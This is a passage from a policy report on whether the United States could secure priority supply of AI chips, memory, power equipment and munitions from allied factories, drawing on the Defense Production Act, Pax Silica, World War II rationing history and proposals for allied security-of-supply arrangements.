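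The White House also opposed the bill. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it, and the administration feared it would interfere with plans to sell American chips widely abroad. By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators would leave the measure out of the final defense bill, and they did.

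The Commerce Department adopted a narrower version of the idea in January 2026, when it agreed to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, an older AI processor. It required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough supply and that production for China would not take factory capacity from chips for American customers. These conditions give American buyers some protection against losing chips to China, but no priority over buyers in allied countries.

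Lawmakers have since concentrated on China. In July 2026 three chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, were likely to be added to the next Senate defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The bills' supporters mainly wanted to deny China AI chips and the equipment to make them.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build a group of allies around the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. Nine more signatories joined in June 2026, including the European Union, the Netherlands and Germany, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Taiwan takes part without having signed, though it endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

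Unlike the SOSAs, Pax Silica therefore includes all the governments whose chip factories the laboratory depends on. The *Pax Silica Declaration* also covers the relevant subjects of semiconductors, computing, minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing, and does not require orders to be for defense.

But the declaration does not commit its signatories to give anyone's orders priority. They share a "vision", "encourage" joint projects and "seek" approaches to supply chain security. The closest they come to promising supply is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technologies shaping the AI economy. That helps a country that wants American AI at least as much as an American company that wants foreign chips. The declaration provides no office to receive requests for faster delivery, no code of conduct for companies and no rule for shortages.

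The signatories' stated reasons for joining fit this reading. The Dutch trade minister hoped membership would strengthen the country's economic security and help it keep its leading role in the chip sector, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). Neither aim requires ASML to serve American customers before Korean ones.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and question the absence of Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The absence of these two countries matters for priority supply because Canada has the strongest legal means of supporting an American request and Mexico is a major source of transformers.

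At the June summit the United States announced one practical project from the group, Pax Pass, which is meant to speed up cargo clearance for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). This could save the laboratory some time on a finished shipment, but it would not make TSMC produce processors any sooner.

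Pax Silica could become more useful if its members trusted each other more. Officials who meet regularly would know whom to call about a late delivery, and informal calls have solved more supply problems than formal requests under the SOSAs. For now, Pax Silica brings the right governments together but doesn't require them to give anything up.

### Who got scarce memory

Manufacturers have given AI customers priority without any government telling them to. Memory became very scarce in late 2025 because demand from data centers exceeded what factories could make. In October, SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. In December, Micron announced it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. People building their own computers had to buy from other suppliers and generally paid more.

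AI companies also sought to secure future production. In October 2025 OpenAI, which did not need a defense ministry to sponsor its request, signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month for its data centers. The letters did not guarantee delivery, but they gave the manufacturers a reason to plan around OpenAI's needs.

A DO rating helps a small military order get past larger and more profitable commercial ones, but in the memory market the AI orders are the large and profitable ones, and they have already pushed phone and computer makers back in the queue. The laboratory would therefore want priority mostly over other data centers, many of them American, that are competing for the same Korean memory stacks. Since the Korean manufacturers are already running at full capacity, faster delivery to Texas would mean slower delivery to a data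 center in Virginia or Seoul.

Commercial priority lasts only while the manufacturer is free to choose its customers. OpenAI's letters of intent would do little to secure its supply if the South Korean government used its shortage powers to direct memory chips to domestic buyers.

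## How much extra production can priority bring?

A customer that already buys most of a factory's output has little to gain from moving to the front of the queue. Suppose a factory makes 100 radar sets a month, regardless of who has priority, and the army takes 40 of them. With complete priority, the army could have all 100, which is 2.5 times as many. If it had already been taking 80, it would get only 1.25 times as many.

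Priority can multiply a buyer's supply by at most 1/s, where s is the buyer's existing share of output. The buyer can make this gain only once, because after it receives all the output, there are no other customers' orders left to displace.

Counting in doublings makes it easier to compare this gain with growth. If the army's share of output is s, complete priority gives it log₂(1/s) doublings. That is about 1.3 doublings for a 40 percent share (a 2.5-fold increase) and 0.3 for an 80 percent share (a 1.25-fold increase). If the factory's output doubled every year and the army kept its 40 percent share, complete priority would let it avoid a wait of about 16 months for 100 sets a month. With an 80 percent share, the wait avoided would be about 4 months.

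| Buyer's share before priority | Largest possible multiple | Doublings | Time saved if output doubles every 12 months | Time saved if output doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 40 months | 30 months |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 16 months | 12 months |
| 72% | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.3 | 4 months | 3 months |

### The American share of AI chips

The available estimates show where AI chips are or who owns them, which only roughly matches who bought them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Allied factories cannot redirect China's own chips to American buyers. Without China's share, the United States has 72 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

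Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and other American companies own chips too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, puts the American share of their total performance at about 75 percent.

If every customer outside the United States and China gave up all its chips, American supply would rise by about a quarter. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so this would put American supply about three months ahead. If those customers gave up half their chips, still a very large concession, the gain would be about a month and a half.

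Priority also affects only new deliveries, not the chips already in data centers. At current growth rates, a year of complete priority would give the United States about 15 percent more total computing power than it would otherwise have.

A single company could gain far more. Suppose the laboratory in Texas gets 10 percent of the world's new AI chips. If it took over every other American order, it would have 72 percent, about seven times as many. Taking the allies' chips as well would raise its share to 90 percent, which is only a quarter more chips than it would have with the American orders alone. Most of the gain would come from other American companies' orders, which Washington can already redirect through Nvidia and the other American chip designers.

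AI laboratories have similarly used money to gain a larger share of the world's computing. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing faster than the world total has grown, and that this becomes harder as their share rises. Eventually their growth depends on total chip production.

The best argument for a bigger gain is that chip factories such as TSMC's could, in principle, use their phone-chip capacity for AI processors. AI's share of all advanced chips is smaller than America's share of AI chips. But AI processors also need memory and packaging. If American AI buyers already took 40 percent of the wafers and 80 percent of the packaging, complete priority for both would raise their supply of finished processors by only a quarter, because packaging would run out first.

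### Priority and repeated doublings

Writers on the industrial explosion consider much larger increases. If output doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold. A country that gained a quarter more output from priority at the start, and kept that priority, would remain a quarter above the level it would otherwise have reached. It would stay four months ahead, but its output would not double any faster.

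Priority saves more time when production grows slowly. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, so a gain of 0.3 doublings would save about six months. Electricity generation takes about four years to double at the start of Binder's build-out. If American buyers took 40 percent of the world's generating equipment, complete priority could save them about five years. An AI leader would therefore gain most from priority for goods whose production expands slowly and of which it buys a small share, such as power equipment, and less from priority for AI chips.

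### When every order is urgent

The 1/s limit is also why a rating helps so little in a factory where most orders already have one. If the army, navy and air force all have the same rating and already take 95 of the factory's 100 radar sets, they can gain at most five more between them.

The United States ran into this problem on a national scale in 1941 and 1942. Its early wartime ratings used the letters A, B and C, each with ten grades, so a manufacturer had to complete an A-1 contract before an A-2. In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain why nearly everything became A-1. An official who gave every contract the top rating could not be at fault if one was late, and contractors tended to put A-1 on every order to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above them.

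After Pearl Harbor, Congress removed the financial limits on military buying, and in the first half of 1942 the armed forces and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts. That was more than the American economy had produced in any earlier year, according to *Defensive War*, part of an official history from 1946. In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications for priority a week.

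By then, a high rating had become a "hunting license" for materials. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the navy, and the synthetic rubber program took valves from escort vessels. The government also allocated materials each quarter, but the officials who issued ratings did not keep within those allocations. Ratings did not expire, so a factory could use one in any quarter.

*Full Tide of War*, another part of the same history, reports that scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 because materials had stopped arriving. A tank plant with plenty of steel but no valves could not finish its tanks, and no one else could use its steel.

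The first remedy was to reduce the military programs. In January 1942 the programs for the year came to about $60 billion, but planners thought the economy could produce at most $40 billion. Industry exceeded that estimate by about 10 percent, which still left a large gap. The army cut its program from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what it received that year.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

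The War Production Board, the agency in charge of wartime industry, also tried to ration materials plant by plant. From the third quarter of 1942, it required some 30,000 metalworking plants to report their orders, stocks and needs, and decided what each could buy. The board had too few staff to do this well, and some of its officials opposed the scheme.

In November 1942 it announced a simpler replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. The plan worked in five steps:

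1. Subcontractors told their customers how much metal each product needed. The customers added their own needs and sent the totals to a "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission.
2. The agencies sent their requests to the War Production Board, which compared them with the expected supply and gave each agency an amount for the quarter.
3. Each agency cut its programs to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
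4. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their suppliers. Every share had an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket for a particular program and month.
5. The mills filled orders that had a number and reported their shipments to the board.

Manufacturers that sold small amounts to many customers could get their allotments directly from the board. Cheating carried the same maximum penalties as breaking the DPAS rules does today.

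An allotment stated a quantity and a date, which was the important difference from the old system. Once the board had approved a program's metal, delivery was "not affected by preference ratings", according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Ratings continued for other goods, and the board could still issue directives in emergencies.

The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By August, the number of claimant agencies had doubled to fourteen (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). For the fourth quarter, the agencies requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of about 15.4 million. It allotted 16.9 million, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. This was still more than the expected supply, but the excess was much smaller than before.

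Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to deserve the credit many historians give it for the near doubling of munitions output from 1942 to 1943. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory, and copper production had peaked the month before. Agencies also passed on to their main contractors only 93 percent of the carbon steel they received for the third quarter, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce.

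The statistics give little support to one possible defense of the plan, that agencies started to economize when the board announced it, months before it became compulsory. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested each type of munitions for changes in its growth rate and found that most sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943.

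A better defense of the plan is that it was meant to improve the mix of products as well as the total. An index of munitions output counts a tank that arrives a year early as fully as a landing craft that arrives in time for an invasion. Even so, these findings make it unlikely that allocation greatly increased total output. Allocation could make a shortage less wasteful, but the extra output came mostly from factories the country had been building and converting since 1940.

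### What this means for DX ratings

The DPAS rules on delivery dates, quantities and how ratings are passed to suppliers avoid some of the mistakes of 1941. But nobody has to check that factories have the capacity to fill all rated orders combined.

In a major war, the Pentagon would have strong reasons to give DX ratings to interceptors, shells, drones and submarines. If it then added AI processors and power equipment, many programs with the same rating would compete for the same chips and skilled workers. DX would then put these programs ahead of lower-priority orders but not ahead of one another, as DO does now. A new rating above DX would help briefly, as the AA and AAA ratings did.

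At that point the government would need to use allocation, with which it has very little recent experience. From fiscal 2018 to 2024, federal agencies issued only one allocation order, for protective equipment and other medical supplies in April 2020, according to GAO. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to become compulsory, partly because the board struggled to find people who understood materials control. The government would probably have the same trouble staffing a plan for chips.

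It would also have less legal reach, because most chip and memory plants are outside the United States, whereas the steel mills of 1943 were inside it.

### Paying for new capacity

Title III of the DPA contains its powers to expand production, which let the government lend to companies, guarantee their bank loans, buy their products and pay subsidies. The government can also make a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a certain amount in the future. That can persuade a company to build a plant it fears would stand idle after the crisis. Schadlow finds that agencies have mostly used grants and rarely used the other tools.

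For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act (DPA), including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress had appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all DPA activities since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and $10 billion of that was for the pandemic.

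Spending so much would be difficult under present rules. The DPA Fund may carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next, so the Pentagon would have to commit nearly all of the sum within a year unless Congress made an exception. Purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for a single shortfall also need an act of Congress. The long-term renewal bill would raise the carryover limit to $2 billion and drop the need for a separate act.

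Past projects have often sustained existing production without increasing it. Eric Chewning, a former defense official, asked Schadlow whether the act was really expanding the industrial base "or just plugging holes". Agencies made 222 Title III investments, worth about $3.2 billion, from fiscal 2018 to 2024. GAO reports that they had completed 85 by November 2024, and that nearly two-thirds of those with known outcomes sustained existing capacity. One helped a shipbuilder through the pandemic. Such support can be worth the money because a closed shipyard is hard to reopen, but it does not increase the number of ships built.

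Few foreign companies are eligible for Title III agreements. The defense authorization law for 2024 expanded Title III so that the Pentagon could make agreements with companies in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, according to Schadlow. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are not on that list, so the Pentagon could not use Title III to help SK Hynix build a memory plant in Korea or ASML expand in the Netherlands, although these are the kinds of factories an AI leader would most want to enlarge.

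Government money may also matter less for chips than for weapons. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, more than thirty times the whole Title III request. A chipmaker with such rich customers can finance a new plant if it believes the demand will last. A missile maker usually has one main customer, whose orders rise and fall with its wars, so a government commitment makes a bigger difference.

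### How long expansion takes

Investment takes years to increase output. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little under three years. US output of 155 mm artillery shells rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 a month roughly three years later, with urgent demand from Ukraine and billions of dollars of public money.

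Simpler projects can be faster. Rheinmetall's new line for Gepard ammunition delivered its first rounds ten months after Switzerland's second refusal. Basic materials took longer during the Korean War, when aluminum output doubled only after four years. American nitrogen capacity rose from 1.6 million tons a year in 1950 to 2.9 million in 1955, according to Schadlow.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think construction time also explains most of the delay in the Second World War. The rapid growth in munitions output that began in January 1942 lasted about two years, even though the country had started its military build-up in 1940 and could convert car factories.

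In the first months of a crisis, using priority to move orders forward may be the only way to get more goods. After two or three years, new plants can add more output than priority could. Priority would have done little to increase the supply of artillery shells in any case, because the Pentagon already controlled most American shell production.

### Priority for machine tools and construction

Priority can also speed up expansion. A government can put a new plant's machine tools, concrete and transformers ahead of other orders, and the plant will open sooner. In the Second World War, the United States had a separate set of ratings for machine tools, called urgency standings, according to *General Priorities Program*. DPAS also allows ratings for production equipment if the government specifically authorizes them.

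Suppose a country's arms plants can make 100 missiles a month and receive 40 percent of all new machine tools, which lets them raise monthly capacity by 20 missiles each year. With complete priority they would receive all the tools, 2.5 times as many, and could raise it by 50 each year. Capacity would then double in two years instead of five, and the new plants would remain after the priority ended.

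The 1/s limit still applies, but now to the number of tools. If toolmakers' output stays the same, the arms plants' annual output grows by 50 missiles each year, and their second doubling takes four more years. The arms plants can keep doubling at the same pace only if the toolmakers expand too, which requires machine tools that the arms plants must then do without for a while.

Priority also shortens only the time a project spends waiting in a queue. If a machine takes a year to arrive and the building takes two years to finish, getting the machine in a month may not open the plant any sooner. Epoch AI similarly argues that robot output cannot grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. Most robot parts are not yet scarce. The main exception is precision gears, which limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Priority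 for those gears would add little output until robot makers got much closer to that limit.

Giving construction priority can also waste scarce materials and labor. In 1942 the government gave high ratings to many factories that it turned out not to need, or could not supply with workers and materials. Building them used up metal and labor that other programs lacked, according to *Defensive War*. Planners warned in March, May and June that construction was out of balance. In April the War Production Board banned expansion without its approval, but it approved the armed forces' projects automatically. New construction fell sharply only after the middle of the year.

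The board allowed some exceptions, mainly for synthetic rubber and aviation gasoline, where it could point to a specific shortage. Limiting priority to such cases is probably the best way to use it for construction, because a few plants can move ahead without delaying everything else.

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are an obvious candidate for priority in making AI chips. Giving American plants first claim on them would increase chipmaking in the United States, but not the number of machines ASML makes. Sending a machine to TSMC's plant in Arizona rather than to one in Taiwan might not get American customers many more chips, since they already place most of TSMC's orders.

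## What changes would make priority supply from allies more dependable?

American plants could get first claim on ASML's machines only if ASML or the Dutch government agreed, and the present arrangement does not require either to do so. Former officials and researchers have suggested many ways to make such help more certain. Some proposals would strengthen the promises or extend them to more countries and companies, while others would reduce how often the United States has to rely on them.

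### Making promises enforceable

The Obama administration tried to negotiate a binding security of supply treaty with Japan. It was worried about Chinese control of rare-earth mining, and American bomb makers were short of neodymium magnets. According to Hasik, the negotiations failed because Japanese corporate lawyers saw little advantage for their companies. Japan later settled for a non-binding arrangement.

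Even a treaty in force may change little. The United States signed defense trade treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia in 2007 so that approved companies could share technology more easily, and the Senate ratified them in 2010. *Developing a “Build Allied” Approach to Increasing Industrial Base Capacity* (McGinn, 2023), a George Mason University study, reports that companies have almost never used them. McGinn, a former Pentagon industrial policy official, blames restrictive wording from the Senate and too little discussion with industry.

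Governments also dislike giving up control of their factories. A treaty that entitled the Pentagon to Swedish amplifiers would presumably entitle other countries to American ammunition. Under a similar treaty with Estonia, the United States would have had to send the HIMARS rounds in April 2026 or violate the agreement.

*Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* (Embree and Fein, 2026), a brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes a three-tier "TRUST bubble" of allies with easier access to American arms technology and joint production. The United States would keep control by setting the standards and retaining the power to revoke a country's privileges. An ally could reasonably insist on the same control over its own factories.

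A commercial contract can bind a foreign company without a treaty. After the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program, the Pentagon let Turkish firms keep supplying parts through 2022 because they had signed contracts. Hasik notes that neither the firms nor the Turkish government tried to end deliveries earlier. According to ExecutiveGov, Norway's Morten Tiller expected future American contracts to require security of supply and said Norwegian firms would support them.

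The radar factory could, for instance, pay the Swedish amplifier company for a fixed delivery slot, with a $500,000 penalty if the company gives the slot to anyone else. The penalty would protect the slot from a customer offering $300,000 extra, but not from one offering $1 million or from a government order.

The factory could also pay the Swedish company to keep some capacity free. Suppose the company makes 100 amplifiers a month and sells them for $20,000 each, of which $8,000 goes to fixed costs and profit. Keeping enough capacity free to make ten a month would cost the company $960,000 a year. Reserving capacity for advanced chips would be far more expensive. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $120 billion, with a gross margin of around 60 percent, so leaving a tenth of its capacity idle would have cost at least $7 billion.

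Companies will not bear that cost themselves. In *Retooling U.S Arms Cooperation for a More Dangerous World*, testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Greenwalt (2025) points out that shareholders object to paying for capacity the government may never use. He estimates that expanding production takes 18 to 24 months once a foreign sale is approved.

A cheaper version would let the amplifier company sell the reserved slots to customers who accept that the radar factory's orders may displace theirs. If those customers wanted a 10 percent discount, the reservation would cost $240,000 a year, a quarter as much as leaving the capacity idle. An AI laboratory could also buy such slots without a defense ministry's help.

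For interceptors, the Pentagon has promised long-term purchases instead. Lockheed Martin has a seven-year agreement to raise annual capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor, from about 600 to 2,000, Defense and Munitions reported. If the increase takes the full seven years, capacity will double about every four years.

Two agreements in August 2026 extended the approach to component makers. *US DoW signs deals for PAC-3, THAAD interceptor production* (Singsit, 2026) puts their value at more than $3 billion. The Department of War said they would help triple production of PAC-3 interceptors and quadruple production of THAAD interceptors. Pentagon negotiators had been pressing contractors to move faster on tentative agreements from earlier in the year, according to *US Signs Deal to Boost Output of Parts for Patriot, THAAD* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). These deals increase output as well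 as securing it, but they commit the government to heavy spending even if demand falls.

### Covering more countries and companies

Of the three partners Hasik proposed in 2021, Japan has signed an arrangement but Taiwan and Mexico have not.

A security of supply arrangement with Taiwan would cost almost nothing to write, and Hasik suggested it as a simpler alternative to subsidizing American chipmakers. The difficulty is diplomatic, because Washington has no formal relations with Taipei. The two sides would probably have to sign through their unofficial offices, and China might retaliate. The arrangement would at least give the Pentagon an official to call about chip-packaging capacity, and Taiwan a formal way to ask for faster delivery of American weapons.

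It would be hard to win support in Mexico for an agreement between defense ministries. An agreement modeled on the Canadian memorandum might be easier, since the US Commerce Department signed that one with a civilian ministry. A Mexican version could cover transformers as well as aircraft parts.

McGinn also recommends amending existing arrangements to address specific areas, including materials, microelectronics and magnets. A microelectronics annex with South Korea could name contacts at SK Hynix and Samsung and settle in advance whether a private data center qualifies for help. Seoul would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of finished processors.

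Codes of conduct also need commercial members, but some firms, such as the Swedish steelmaker SSAB, have stayed out of their country's code. Hasik proposes giving code members a common brand to use in marketing to American buyers. That might attract a small radar supplier, but a memory-chip maker with customers in China could lose more business than it gained. Commercial firms are more likely to sign if the code guarantees compensation for displaced orders. The Swedish and Dutch codes leave that compensation to negotiation.

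Pax Silica could be another place to negotiate such terms. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that provides for five working groups on protecting strategic technologies, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. A working group could agree on a contact point for late orders much sooner than governments could agree on a treaty.

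### Getting officials to use the arrangements

According to McGinn, nobody had directly invoked a security of supply arrangement by 2023. To address officials' ignorance of the arrangements, Hasik proposes sending a memorandum to everyone who manages Pentagon purchases, then teaching the subject at the department's own universities. Both are cheap, but a memorandum is easy to forget. GAO found that the Pentagon set up 303 acquisition-related international arrangements in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, so a program manager has many others to keep track of.

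McGinn proposes that the armed services consider international cooperation in program managers' annual appraisals. Managers now answer mainly for cost and schedule, so they have little reason to spend time on a foreign supplier before something goes wrong.

MITRE's *Strengthening Allied Defense Cooperation*, a 2025 paper from a nonprofit that advises the US government, proposes annual working groups between American and allied buyers. It also proposes relaxing a legal rule that staff exchanges must be one for one, and creating a shared portal with current data on allied industry. The radar factory might learn from the portal that a Finnish company had spare amplifier capacity, and so would not need priority in Sweden. The portal would also be a valuable target for spies, because it would show where allied supply chains are weakest.

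Greenwalt proposes a Defense War Production Board under the deputy secretary so that someone senior is responsible. It would have one assistant secretary for industrial production and another for international cooperation. The board could settle disputes between offices, but setting it up would take officials' time just when they needed to resolve shortages.

Mock requests would reveal more than any of these measures. The Pentagon could choose 20 real components, send mock requests for them to five allied ministries and measure how long each ministry took to find the right company and get an answer. It could also publish the number of real requests each year and how many succeeded, without naming companies. Some allies would resist publication because it might embarrass a ministry that often refused. Neither step would make companies more willing to upset their other customers.

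### Deciding who waits

No agreement covers how to divide the Swedish amplifiers if the Nordic countries and the United States all want them. Hasik doubts that governments would accept a complete "pecking order", but thinks they should discuss one before a war with Russia forces them to decide.

Even a simple formula, such as dividing output in proportion to orders, rewards buyers who ask for too much. Suppose the Swedish company can make 100 amplifiers in June, and Sweden orders 60, Finland 40 and the United States 100. They would get 30, 20 and 50. If the United States doubled its order to 200, it would get about 67, while Sweden would get 20 and Finland 13. Every buyer would learn to inflate its orders, as American contractors did in 1942.

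Basing shares on past purchases would remove that incentive but leave little for a country that had just been attacked and had never bought many amplifiers. Shares could instead depend on who paid for the factory. *Strengthening America's Defense Industrial Base Through Supply Chain Diversification and International Partnerships* (Zides, Miller and colleagues, 2025), another MITRE paper, proposes "innovation compacts" in which allies share the costs of developing and producing a system. A compact could add that a country that pays for a fifth of a production line gets a fifth of its output. That is probably the easiest rule to defend to voters, although it favors rich countries.

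In 1974 the founding members of the International Energy Agency agreed on a formula for sharing oil if supplies fell by 7 percent. They never activated it in the next fifty years, and in several crises they released oil from their stockpiles instead. Oil is also much easier to share than amplifiers, because a barrel from one country can usually replace a barrel from another.

The United States prefers to decide for itself which customers get arms first. According to Embree and Fein, Secretary Hegseth said in May 2026 that it was moving "model allies" to the front of the line for arms sales. Embree and Fein propose tiers that would make the ranking more predictable by judging countries on six criteria, including defense spending and their industries' contributions to American defense. But allies have little reason to give American orders priority in their factories if Washington can change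 the ranking at any time.

### Needing priority less often

Stockpiles are the simplest way to reduce dependence. Hasik suggests building them through advance orders, which give the supplier business and the buyer time to solve a problem. Each guided bomb in the Japanese case needed only 30 grams of magnets. A 300-kilogram stockpile would have been enough for 10,000 bombs and, for that one use, a good substitute for a treaty.

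Storage suits some of an AI leader's needs better than others. Magnets, gears and standard transformers keep well, while photoresist often lasts only months. Processors lose value as better ones appear, and a company racing to build data centers would rather install them than store them.

Greenwalt proposes a separate stockpile of American weapons ready for export, paid for through a revolving Pentagon fund or government-backed loans. The stockpile would shorten the wait for allies, who might then be more willing to help in return. But the Iran war showed that Washington may keep finished weapons even when a customer has a contract for them, so an ally would be safer with a stockpile on its own territory.

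#### Licenses to build at home

A country that can't import goods may still be able to get the designs and make the goods itself. During the Second World War, the Allies built thousands of Swiss Oerlikon and Swedish Bofors guns under license because Axis forces controlled the routes from the original factories. In March 2020, the medical device company Medtronic published the design and software of one of its ventilators so that others could make it.

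Hasik wants contracts and codes of conduct to require suppliers to license production, for a fee, when a crisis interrupts deliveries. He limits the proposal to products simple enough to copy. A Swedish bracket might qualify, but an American factory could not build a lithography machine from ASML's drawings within any useful time. Companies would worry about training a future competitor, and some might refuse to sign a code with such a clause.

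#### Co-production

Building a product in two countries takes longer to arrange but leaves a working factory in each. When the AMRAAM air-to-air missile fell two years behind schedule, the Norwegian company Nammo developed an alternative rocket motor. McGinn credits it with rescuing the schedule and adding capacity that was critical when demand surged. Italy and Japan have final assembly lines for the F-35, and the Italian parliament approved $775 million to build the one in Cameri.

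Co-production can also give each side leverage over the other. When Britain and France gave up their own early-warning aircraft to join NATO's program, they required Boeing to buy many British and French components. Hasik describes this as a form of security, since either side could interrupt the other's supply. This arrangement works best when an interruption would hurt both sides about equally.

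American rules cause much of the difficulty. According to McGinn, the Pentagon has 13 separate processes for deciding which technology it may share with foreign partners. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that respondents in a survey of countries with procurement memoranda called these reviews and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the main US arms export rules, "particularly challenging". Greenwalt says foreign companies keep their best technology out of joint projects because the rules could later restrict their own sales.

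Congress adopted one of McGinn's recommendations by exempting Australia and the United Kingdom from many ITAR requirements, effective September 2024. Greenwalt considers the exemption far too narrow. Embree and Fein note that it leaves out almost all missile technology, which the allies most need to produce.

Some joint projects are going ahead anyway. The Heritage brief cites co-production of NASAMS with Norway and an older Patriot interceptor with Germany. Poland now hosts a maintenance plant for PAC-3 missiles and signed a statement of intent with the Pentagon on industrial cooperation on 10 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth, Poland's Kosiniak-Kamysz Sign Defense Industry Statement of Intent at Pentagon* (2026).

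#### Foreign plants on American soil

When a foreign company builds a plant in the United States, the plant becomes subject to rated orders. Hasik's 2024 Atlantic Council study, *Friend-sourcing military procurement*, gives the example of the Lakota, a European helicopter that Airbus assembles in Mississippi. The US Army has bought 481, and the program has had no significant delays. The study also warns that moving all production of a Norwegian anti-ship missile to the United States might raise labor costs.

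This is the easiest proposal to win support for in Washington because it creates American jobs, but winning support abroad is harder. A Taiwanese government might fear that the United States would have less reason to defend the island once TSMC's best plants were in Arizona.

"Buy at home" rules encourage such plants but work against most other forms of cooperation. McGinn calls tighter rules counterproductive, because the main weakness is that too many parts have only one or two suppliers, and some allies are better at mining or making magnets. Such rules can also cover goods that have little to do with security. The 2021 defense authorization law extended a domestic purchasing requirement to stainless steel cutlery, which Hasik describes as a handout to the only American manufacturer. Zides and colleagues try to reconcile domestic production with allied cooperation through a "domestic-first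 principle," under which the United States would turn to allies where they add resilience. Their caution is reasonable, since a foreign supplier can fail for reasons Washington cannot control.

### How soon each change could help

The times in the table are rough estimates, and they assume that the governments or companies involved want to proceed.

| Proposal | Time before it could help | Progress by late 2026 |
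|---|---|---|
| Training and exercises | Months | Researchers were still calling for more contact with allies in 2025 |
| Reserved slots at an existing plant | Months | Available to any buyer willing to pay |
| Arrangement with Taiwan or Mexico | Months | Neither has signed |
| Stockpiles of parts | Months to two years | Common for individual programs; no export stockpile on the scale Greenwalt proposes |
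| Codes for commercial firms | A year or more | No published code in the ten newest partner countries |
| Crisis licensing | A year or more for simple products | Proposed |
| Co-production | Two years or more | Under way for several missiles and the F-35 |
| New foreign-owned plants in the United States | About three years for chips | TSMC is producing in Arizona |
| Binding treaty or sharing formula | Several years | The attempt with Japan failed |

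The quick measures would mostly help when a few components are late. Large orders would need the slower measures or a great deal of reserved capacity. Several of the quick measures also have to be in place before a crisis. A government that starts stockpiling magnets during a shortage takes them from factories that need them immediately, and a company with a full order book has no free production slots to sell.
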